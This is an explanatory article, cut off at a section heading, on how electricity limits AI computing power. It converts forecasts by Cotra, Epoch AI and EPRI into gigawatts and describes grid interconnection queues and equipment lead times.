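# Electricity as a limit on AI computing power, and its absence from forecasts made before 2024

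## Computing power, electric power and why forecasters track them

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. The more computation a developer can pay for, the larger the systems it can train and the more people it can serve. Forecasters predicting when AI will reach some level of ability have therefore often started by projecting compute. Before 2024, most of them based these projections on how much money developers would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, and they rarely considered electricity.

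By 2024 developers were discussing sites that would need gigawatts of power, as much as a large city uses, and a supply of that size can take years to arrange. That year Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, examined what might stop AI training from growing at its usual pace until 2030. It compared electric power with chip manufacturing, training data and delays inside the computers, and concluded that power would probably run short first, but that growth could probably continue to 2030. Researchers still disagree about how much power has slowed AI.

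### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. The computation used to train an AI system is measured by the total number of FLOP. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates this total at about 10²⁶ for a recent training run at the frontier of the field. If every person on Earth did one operation each second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

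A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but Epoch AI puts the total at 4 × 10²⁵, or 40% of that. Training runs fall short of peak speed because chips in a big cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

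Developers own many kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the combined 8-bit speed of the chips at a site by the speed of one H100, according to *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centers.

Compute has two main uses, training and inference. In training, computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. By Ostrovsky's figures, an answer takes roughly 100 trillion operations, so a frontier training run uses about as much compute as a trillion answers. Total inference can still be substantial compared with training, since ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. At OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run took less than a quarter of the compute budget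 for research and development. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

Training and inference differ mostly in where they use electricity. A training run connects its chips for weeks or months, and developers have preferred to keep those chips on one campus, so that site's supply must meet the whole load. Inference can easily be split among many sites.

### Why compute serves as a proxy for progress

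Forecasters track compute because they can count it and extrapolate it, whereas nobody can measure how capable AI will be in 2030. Compute also tracks ability fairly well. Epoch AI judged that for language models, extra compute probably explains most of the gains from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Training compute rose about 10,000-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, which could write rudimentary text, and its GPT-4 in 2023, which could solve fairly hard problems. When Epoch AI wrote, training compute across the field was growing around fourfold a year.

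Compute is a loose proxy for AI progress because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Epoch AI was less sure of compute's share of that progress once it counted the refinements that developers make after pretraining. Forecasters account for software with "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for software quality. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave the example of one FLOP with 2025 software being worth ten with 2020 software. In most simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), more than half of the progress toward human-level AI comes from software. Software research also needs compute to run experiments, so a shortage of electricity would slow it as well.

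The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks compute-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both used the method to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, when few of their contemporaries expected this. But Hans Moravec's first estimate, made in 1988, was 2010, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline model predicts when AI will first reach some milestone, while a takeoff model predicts how long AI will take to go from some limited set of abilities to matching or passing people at most cognitive work.

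METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) estimates when AI will do more than 99% of the work of AI research and development. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the median of its simulations fell in 2032. The forecast does not cover takeoff, meaning the later period from AI that can replace the best researchers to superintelligence.

Davidson's report was mainly about takeoff, which it defined as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. This took about three years in the median simulation. Takeoff starts later in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, running from human-level AI, which is roughly where Davidson's takeoff ends, to superintelligence. Davidson guessed that this later period would last less than a year.

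How much electricity a takeoff needs depends on where it is taken to start. Davidson's best guess was that the last system in this progression would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Some of that increase has to come from more chips, which would draw more power during takeoff. A takeoff that starts later and is driven mostly by better software depends much less on new power plants.

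One model can serve both purposes. Davidson's model also gave a median date of 2043 for AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures Model covers the period from the automation of coding to superintelligence. For either purpose, the forecaster needs to project future compute. METR, for instance, projected that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. A forecaster who makes such a projection also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that there will be enough chips, buildings and electricity to support it.

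### Power, energy and capacity

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy or a plant supplies it. A watt-hour is a unit of energy, the total used or supplied over time. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for an hour uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour. A thousand kilowatts (kW) make a megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW).

Public debate about AI often focuses on energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. To judge whether the local grid can carry a new data center campus, a developer needs to know how many megawatts the site will draw at once, which can't be learned from the energy used per message.

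Installed capacity is the most power that a plant can supply or a site can take. Average draw is the power a site actually takes, averaged over a period, and average generation is the matching figure for a plant. These averages can be far below capacity. The US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* puts the capacity of the country's larger power plants at 1,281 GW at the end of 2025 and their generation that year at 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours. Dividing that generation by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about 506 GW, or 40% of capacity. The same calculation gives 477 GW for 2023. A developer cannot count on all of the unused capacity, because solar panels produce nothing at night and some gas plants exist mainly to cover the few hours a day when demand peaks.

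Data centers also draw less power on average than their full capacity. Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, found that its data-center customers draw 60% of their capacity on average, and experts consulted by Epoch AI put the usual figure at 40 to 50%. Epoch AI therefore estimated in 2024 that US data centers of all kinds drew a little over 20 GW on average and had about 40 GW of capacity. Grid planners have to plan for the higher figure, since all those computers might be busy on the same hot afternoon.

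### From the chip to the facility

A chip's rated power is less than half of what the site needs in order to run it. The chip shares its server with ordinary processors and memory, the servers need network equipment to connect them, and the building adds cooling, lighting and the losses from converting electricity. The standard measure of the building's part is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

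PUE = facility power ÷ power of the computing equipment

With a PUE of 1.2, every 100 watts for the computers require 120 watts for the facility.

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 requires about 1.7 kW of electricity. It multiplies the chip's rated maximum of 700 watts by 1.96 to account for servers and networking, then by a PUE of 1.2, which gives about 1,650 watts before rounding. In December 2025 Epoch AI made a similar calculation for Nvidia's newer GB200 servers. It multiplied chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for equipment outside the servers and 1.4 for the building, a combined factor of 2.44. The chips therefore get about 41% of the electricity, nearly the same share as with the H100.

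Companies usually report PUE as an annual average, total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. A planner needs the ratio of total power capacity to computing capacity at the peak, which tends to be higher because cooling uses the most power in summer. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site.

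The power in "a one-gigawatt data center" can mean either what the computing equipment needs or what the whole facility needs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW in November 2026. This Amazon site in Indiana serves Anthropic, and the figure covers only its computing equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole facility would need about 1,240 MW from the grid or a power plant. Such estimates are rough, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

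### How large a gigawatt is

An average US household draws about 1.2 kW around the clock. One H100 running at full load, including its share of the facility's power use, draws somewhat more. The 16,000 chips used to train Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 MW, which is the average use of about 23,000 households and an ordinary load for an industrial customer.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares a gigawatt to the average electricity use of Seattle, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares it to that of around a million US homes. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

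| | Power | H100s it could run, at 1.7 kW each | Relative to average US generation in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B | 27 MW | 16,000 | 0.006% |
| One-gigawatt campus | 1 GW | about 590,000 | 0.2% |
| AI data centers worldwide, end of 2025 | about 30 GW | about 18 million | 6% |
| Average US generation, 2023 | 477 GW | about 280 million | 100% |

The H100 column is useful only for comparison, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a gigawatt-scale site that Elon Musk's xAI was building, to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026.

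One campus of this size would use about a five-hundredth of the electricity that the United States generates. The country has that much, but a developer needs it at one site by the time the chips arrive. A forecaster who counts only dollars and chips assumes that it will be there. How much did limits on electricity change the amount of computing power, both in the projections and in what developers later built? And what does the absence of electricity from most forecasts made before 2024 show about how forecasters build their models?

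## Converting a compute forecast into megawatts

A forecaster who has projected the compute for a future training run can also estimate how much power it will need. This takes a few more assumptions, mainly about how long the run will last and how much computation the chips will deliver per watt.

### From FLOP to watts

Over a training run, each chip performs its peak FLOP/s, multiplied by its utilization (the fraction of peak speed that it achieves) and by the length of the run in seconds. Dividing the run's total compute by this amount gives the number of chips:

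chips = training FLOP ÷ (duration × utilization × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The power follows from the number of chips:

power = chips × watts per chip, including overhead

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the run required about 16,000 chips. At 1.7 kW per chip, they needed 27 MW.

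The match with Meta's real cluster proves little, because the 40% utilization figure comes from that cluster. A forecaster has to guess the utilization of a future run. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives 30 to 40% as typical of large runs. At 30%, Meta would have needed about 21,000 chips and 36 MW. Even the durations of past runs are uncertain. EPRI gives 90 days for the Llama run, which would put utilization at 32%.

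The overhead is easier to estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.03 to account for the other computing equipment, then by a PUE of 1.10 for 2025. The result for an H100 is about 1,560 watts, 8% less than Epoch AI's figure.

A chip's speed and its wattage affect the result only through their ratio, the energy efficiency of compute. The two formulas therefore reduce to one:

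power = training FLOP ÷ (duration × utilization × FLOP/s per watt)

An H100 delivers about 5.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt with 16-bit numbers, including overhead power. Spreading the same work over a longer run reduces the power needed but not the total energy. At full load, the Llama cluster would have used about 47 gigawatt-hours in its 72 days. If Meta had spread the work over a year, it would have needed about 5 MW instead of 27. A developer that is short of power can therefore train for longer, if it can wait for the model.

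### Why power grows more slowly than compute

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew about 22 MW. xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with about 20 times as much compute, using at least 100,000 H100s that needed about 150 MW. Power rose only about sevenfold, mostly because the chips were newer and partly because the run was longer, perhaps 120 days compared with 90 to 100 for GPT-4.

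To get the yearly growth in power, EPRI divides the growth in compute by the growth in run length and in chip efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year, runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient, then power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold. This is close to the 2.2-fold yearly growth that EPRI found in the power of the largest runs since 2018. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also found 2.2-fold growth, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 2.6. It extrapolated from the 35 MW that Google's Gemini Ultra needed and projected a one-gigawatt run in 2028.

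How fast chips gain efficiency depends on which chips one counts. Efficiency rose 26% a year in a dataset of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and 40% a year among nine widely used AI chips since 2019. The second estimate has a range of 30 to 60% because the sample is small. Nvidia's B200 is 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100, but has a rated power of 1,000 watts instead of 700. That makes it 62% more efficient, or 27% a year over the two years between the chips. In a five-year forecast, 26% a year compounds to a factor of 3.2 and 40% to a factor of 5.4.

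Lower-precision arithmetic adds to this, because the H100 can run up to twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers at the same rated power. Developers can make that switch only once, though, and they may not get the full doubling, because coarser numbers can make training less accurate or leave the chips waiting more often. By mid-2025, DeepSeek and Nvidia had both trained models at least partly in 8-bit precision.

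Longer training runs have been the other large saving in power. Durations have grown by 26% a year since 2010 among notable models, and by about 50% a year since 2018 among the ten largest at any time. This growth can't continue for long. Sevilla and colleagues calculated in 2022 that a run should never last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later, with better chips and algorithms, would finish at the same time with a better model. At 26% a year, a 100-day run would reach 400 days, close to that limit, in six years.

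EPRI acknowledges that the growth rates affect each other, which makes dividing one by the others less reliable. A developer with more efficient chips may train a bigger model instead of saving electricity. If power limits the size of the run, doubling FLOP/s per watt doubles the compute and leaves the megawatts unchanged. The method works best while developers can get all the power they want and choose the size of their runs for other reasons. In the method's favor, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, even as chips, algorithms and the kinds of model that developers build have changed greatly.

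### How much power a training run might need in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. With the same chips, the same 16-bit arithmetic and the same 72 days, this would take about 136 GW, more than a quarter of average US generation. But Epoch AI expected large savings by then:

- Chips would become 4 times as efficient, since FLOP/s per watt had improved by about 28% a year.
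- Training in 8-bit numbers would give another factor of 2.
- Runs would last 3 times as long, following a trend of 20% a year.

Together these make a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times the power of the Llama run is about 6 GW.

Later estimates range more widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Starting point | Power in 2030 |
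|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest training run | 27 MW in 2024 | 6 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Leading supercomputer | 300 MW in March 2025 | 9 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | Largest training run | About 80 MW at the start of 2025 | 4–16 GW |

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated from the computing systems used for AI, starting with Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025. They found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled about every 13 months. They projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW and have two million chips, with hardware costing $200 billion. A single training run might not use all of such a system. They estimate that the largest company-owned systems from 2019 to 2025 were about ten times as fast as the largest training run at the time required, although xAI seems to have used all of the early Colossus for Grok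 3.

EPRI started with a trend line for the power draw of the largest training runs, which was about 80 MW at the start of 2025, and projected that it would grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year. After five years, the largest runs would draw between 4 GW and 16 GW, or about 9.5 GW at the median growth rate of 2.6-fold.

Much of the gap between that forecast and the 6 GW forecast in 2024 comes from efficiency, and little comes from the length of training runs, which both forecasts put at around 200 days in 2030. Epoch AI assumed an eightfold gain in computation per watt. EPRI assumed a gain of between fourfold, if chips stay on trend, and eightfold, if 8-bit training also becomes standard. EPRI considered the upper end of its range less likely to be achievable, and it didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply so much power.

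Policy documents have followed these revisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW of power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raised the estimate to 4 to 16 GW and said that electricity supply would probably allow runs of around 10 GW.

Known training runs have not become much longer. Grok 3 trained for about 120 days, only slightly longer than GPT-4, and the longest disclosed run among recent large models is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. Developers who release a new model every few months have good reason to keep runs short. If runs in 2030 still lasted 120 days, Epoch AI's 2024 calculation would give about 10 GW instead of 6.

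It is harder to tell whether single runs have kept growing, because developers now disclose little. In August 2025, the most power-intensive runs EPRI could identify were Grok 3 and Grok 4, at about 150 MW. EPRI forecast that the largest run of late 2026 would need 360 to 620 MW. Ostrovsky's 2026 figure for a recent frontier run, about 10²⁶ FLOP, is a round number, but it is lower than the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 3 and does not suggest that single runs are still quadrupling every year. Some developers expected much faster growth. Anthropic, for example, predicted in March 2025 that a frontier run would need a 5 GW network of data centers by 2027.

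The final run also accounts for only a small part of developers' chip use, so total demand may matter more than the size of any one run. EPRI estimated total demand from investment. In 2025 the largest cloud companies planned to invest up to $371 billion in AI data centers. About half of such spending goes on chips, and a B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000, so the companies could buy around 5 million chips. Each chip needs almost 2 kW including overhead, so together they would need about 10 GW. AI data centers would reach about 100 GW worldwide by 2030 if investment grew by 40% a year, or 60 GW if it grew by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence projected. Both figures start from 10 GW of existing capacity in 2025, which was probably too low, since Epoch AI later put the total at about 30 GW by the end of that year.

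The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts' median forecast was that AI would account for 7.4% of US electricity consumption by the end of 2030. At the 2025 level of generation, that would be an average draw of about 37 GW.

### The power implied by the biological-anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was among the most detailed compute-based forecasts made before 2024. Cotra defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it might take to train such a system, then projected when a developer could afford that much. The projections were in dollars and FLOP per dollar, but they can be converted into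 watts.

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, spending in the forecast then doubles every two years until it nears 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Some comparisons give a doubling time of 2.5 years instead. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* suggests this is because the two-year rate applies only until 2040, and slower growth afterward raises the average doubling time over the century. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years.

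Suppose the 2025 run lasts 100 days and uses H100s. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Cotra assumed chips would achieve about a third of their peak speed. At that rate, an H100 performs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and that much computation costs $3 at Cotra's price. A billion dollars then buys 333 million chip-hours, enough to run 139,000 chips for 100 days. Those chips would need about 240 MW. For later years, the power needed also depends on how fast efficiency improves, so the table below gives results for improvements of 26% and 40% a year.

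Starting from the price of hardware gives a similar answer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus had $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW, or 43 MW per billion dollars. If hardware makes up half the cost of a run and a developer spreads the purchase price over four years, the 100-day run uses up $500 million of the value of a $7.3 billion cluster. At Colossus's ratio, that cluster would need about 310 MW. EPRI argues that power per dollar should stay roughly constant, because chips improve at similar rates per watt and per dollar. If so, power doubles every two years along with spending.

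| | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $5.7 billion | $181 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ |
| Power, if efficiency improves 26% a year | 240 MW | 1.7 GW | 85 GW |
| Power, if efficiency improves 40% a year | 240 MW | 1.0 GW | 18 GW |
| Power, from hardware prices | 310 MW | 1.8 GW | 57 GW |

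The figures for 2040 are much less certain than the others. They would fall by about two-thirds if spending doubled every 2.5 years, and every figure in the power rows would halve if runs lasted 200 days. Cotra's curves also flatten as they approach their limits, so steady doubling overstates the later years. On the other hand, the lowest figure for 2040, 18 GW, requires chips about 156 times as efficient as the H100. Ho and colleagues, whom EPRI cites, estimated in 2023 that the efficiency of processors of the current kind could improve between 50-fold and 1,000-fold, with a median of 200. The 18 GW figure therefore assumes that chipmakers get most of the way to that median limit in 15 years.

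Cotra's spending path was not unusually steep. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, also written before 2024, projected that the cost of the largest training run would pass $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. If power per dollar stayed constant, a run costing that much would need more than 70 GW.

The power implied for 2025 was close to the power actually used. Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, matching Cotra's figure for that year. Training drew about 150 MW, less than the table gives, because the run was longer than the table assumes and xAI probably got more computation out of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus as a whole needed about 280 MW.

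The table implies that a training run would need 1 to 1.8 GW in 2030, but by November 2026 Amazon's New Carlisle campus already had computing equipment needing about 1 GW. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed plans for about 1.6 GW at Colossus 2 in 2026 and 2.2 GW at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in 2027. These figures fit a 2025 assessment by John Crox, described in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that Cotra and Davidson both underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. The comparison is loose because a campus can serve many users at once, while Cotra was forecasting a single training run.

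Whether power was negligible on Cotra's path depends on the year. The 2025 load of 240 MW was large for a data center but within the range of existing sites. The 2030 load would be less than half a percent of average US generation, so a forecaster considering national supply could reasonably have ignored it. It would have been a problem at a single site, because even the biggest aluminum smelters, which are among the factories that use the most power, need only about a gigawatt. By 2040 one training run would take 4 to 17% of average US generation in 2025, excluding inference and other developers' training.

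Cotra gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and about a 47% chance of arriving before 2050. Most of the probability before 2050 therefore fell in years when, by Cotra's numbers, the largest training run would need gigawatts or tens of gigawatts.

Forecasters who considered electricity generally treated it as part of the price of compute. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists energy among the costs in that price. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* puts energy at around 10% of the cost of hardware and leaves it out of its figures.

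Some forecasts implied negligible power use. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, predicted several of the quantities in Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their predictions with Cotra's. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run was about $35 million in 2024 and about $100 million in 2030. Assuming the slower decline in compute prices that they predicted and efficiency gains of 26% a year, those runs would need about 15 MW and 30 MW. GPT-4, released in 2023, needed 22 MW.

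## Why gigawatts take years to obtain, and how developers shorten the wait

Cotra's forecast, converted into watts, implies that a single training run will need at least a gigawatt in 2030. A developer that wants this much power at one site has to arrange it early, because a data center can be built faster than the lines, transformers and power plants that supply it. The time between deciding to obtain something and having it in operation is its lead time. The industry calls the lead time for electricity at a data center site the time to power.

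Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data center could take up to two years. Epoch AI, which tracks construction by satellite, assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after it gets its roof, unless cooling or power equipment arrives late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh said that companies also typically ask for power within two years, and that 50 to 60% of projects would probably be late (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

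### From the request to first power

Suppose a developer wants 1 GW for a new campus in Texas. ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of the state, treats any site that needs more than 75 MW as a large user. Such a site must go through interconnection, the process of study, approval and construction required before a large user or a power plant can connect to the grid. Engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines or transformers that would overload. They then work out which upgrades would prevent the overloads and how much those upgrades would cost, and the developer decides whether to continue.

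ERCOT used to study these requests one at a time. Each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, and staff then had to redo them (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT had designed the process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a new process in which ERCOT studies many projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. Developers had to submit their documents by July 10. In spring 2027 ERCOT will tell each one how much power the grid can reliably deliver, which may be less than the developer requested. Developers will then have until about June to post financial security and prove that they control the land, and ERCOT will publish its final plan for grid upgrades in the fall. The planning therefore takes at least 14 months, even though these projects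 had already completed some of their studies. Other developers must wait for the next batch, which opens to applications in summer 2027.

Equipment can take longer than planning. A campus this large needs big transformers, which change the voltage, and circuit breakers, which cut the current during a fault. Anthropic put the lead time for both from US manufacturers at about three years. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the special steel in transformer cores is in short supply.

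If existing lines can't carry another gigawatt to the site, the wait is much longer. New US transmission projects have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, partly because state commissions have to approve them. A developer can sometimes avoid this delay by choosing a site where the lines have spare capacity.

The grid also needs enough power plants to serve the new campus at peak demand. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a new gas plant takes about four years. They allow 36 months for turbine delivery, based on the fastest time any manufacturer reported, and about 13 months for the construction that can't start until the turbines arrive (30% of a 42-month job). Manufacturers quote waits of four to seven years for some turbines. A plant that will sell power to the grid also needs its own interconnection. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had applied for interconnection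 a median of 4.8 years earlier, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

Local governments and voters can add to the wait. Zoning reviews may take years, and on November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Arshad 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). A developer that loses a site this way may have to file a new interconnection request elsewhere.

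| | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt-scale data center | Up to 2 years |
| Planning a large user's connection, Texas Batch Zero | At least 14 months |
| Transformers and circuit breakers from US manufacturers | About 3 years |
| New gas plant, including turbine delivery | About 4 years |
| Power plant, from grid application to operation | 4.8 years (median) |
| New transmission line | More than 10 years (average) |

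These times overlap, so adding them together would overstate the wait. For example, a developer willing to risk the money can order transformers before ERCOT finishes its plan. A site gets full power when the last item it needs is ready, but it may open earlier with part of its supply.

### The queue for power plants and the queue for large users

Most published waiting times are for power plants, which wait in a separate grid-connection queue from data centers. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) also gives 55 months for plants completed in 2024, up from 22 months in 2008. Interconnection.fyi puts the median at 5.5 years for plants finished in 2025, longer than the 4.8 years of early 2026.

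More than half of this time passes before the developer signs an interconnection agreement. In 2025 the median developer waited well over three years to sign one, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of newer data from Rand's group.

The figures are a poor guide to what a new applicant will face, because plants finished in 2025 had typically entered the queue around 2020, before federal regulators overhauled the process. They are also incomplete, since Rand and colleagues had completion dates for only 72% of operating projects. Developers now give up sooner, which is an early sign of faster studies. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025.

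Comparable figures for data centers are scarce. PJM (2026), which operates the largest US grid, has no queue for large users and relies on utilities to report the demand they expect. Newkirk and colleagues used power-plant waits as a substitute and estimated 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. A data center's wait may be shorter, because it can connect without a new plant if existing plants and lines have spare capacity. But where capacity is short, it may not get full service until new plants get through their own queue.

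Large users' requests to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for connection rose from 38 GW in September 2022 to 439 GW in May 2026, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tally of ERCOT's slides. The May 2026 total is five times the grid's record demand of 85.5 GW, and nearly 90% of it is for data centers. When the total was just over 200 GW, 80 projects were for more than 1 GW each, and most developers hoped to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. By March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9 GW to switch on, and 3.9 GW was operating. Most of the requests are recent, so the gap between the power requested and the power approved or operating does not measure how many projects fail.

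Even so, developers will abandon many of the projects in both queues. Applying has been cheap, and developers can't learn what a connection will cost until the grid operator has studied it, so they apply before they have customers. Some request connections for the same project in several places. Long waits encourage this, because a developer who might need power in five years has a reason to claim a place now. Of the power-plant capacity that entered queues from 2000 to 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even among projects with a signed agreement, developers withdraw more than 40%.

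When a project withdraws, grid operators may have to redo studies that assumed it would pay for an upgrade, which can slow the projects that remain. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already operating when a new study raised its upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million.

Grid operators now try to screen out speculative requests. Texas asks for security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million per gigawatt, according to the energy-data company Enverus. That is a small sum for a developer like OpenAI, whose 1.2 GW campus in Abilene will cost well over $40 billion, but a large one for a speculator without a customer. Enverus expected 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW to enter Texas's Batch Zero, about 5% of the power that large users had requested. PJM has utilities ask customers whether they have filed duplicate requests elsewhere.

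Federal rules may also shorten the study stage. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users. The orders change no rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). According to Bracewell (2026), FERC took no action in areas without a regional operator. Five operators responded in November with separate plans. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the plans as sweeping.

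PJM (2026) plans to study power plants and large users together in one year instead of two. It would also offer large users an interim service while utilities build the upgrades, which could bring their first power forward by more than the faster study would. PJM asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators concentrated on flexible loads and on users that bring their own capacity. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's plan would slow connections down. Even if the faster study works as PJM intends, it won't shorten the three-year wait for a transformer.

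### Enough energy but too little deliverable capacity

The United States could generate enough electricity over a year to supply many more data centers. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity sat unused half the time in 2024, according to Works in Progress. But a developer needs deliverable capacity, meaning power that can reach its site even when other demand is highest. A grid with plenty of energy can still lack deliverable capacity at certain hours or in certain places.

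There may be too few power plants to meet demand at peak hours. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, and ERCOT has forecast a shortfall in summer 2028. A new plant adds less than its full capacity at the peak. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) estimates that grid planners can rely on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity during peak demand, and it divides solar capacity by five to estimate how much data center capacity the panels could support.

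In other cases the plants have power to spare but the lines from them are full. Grid operators then have to run expensive plants near customers instead of cheaper ones farther away. This congestion and other grid inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. A single site can be badly short of power even when its region is not. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, enough for about 5,000 to 6,000 H100s.

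Developers choose a workaround based on which of these problems they have. Cutting power use for a few hours helps when a region has too few power plants to meet peak demand, and moving part of a training run to another site helps when local power lines are full. Building power plants at the data center can solve both problems.

### Contracts with existing power plants

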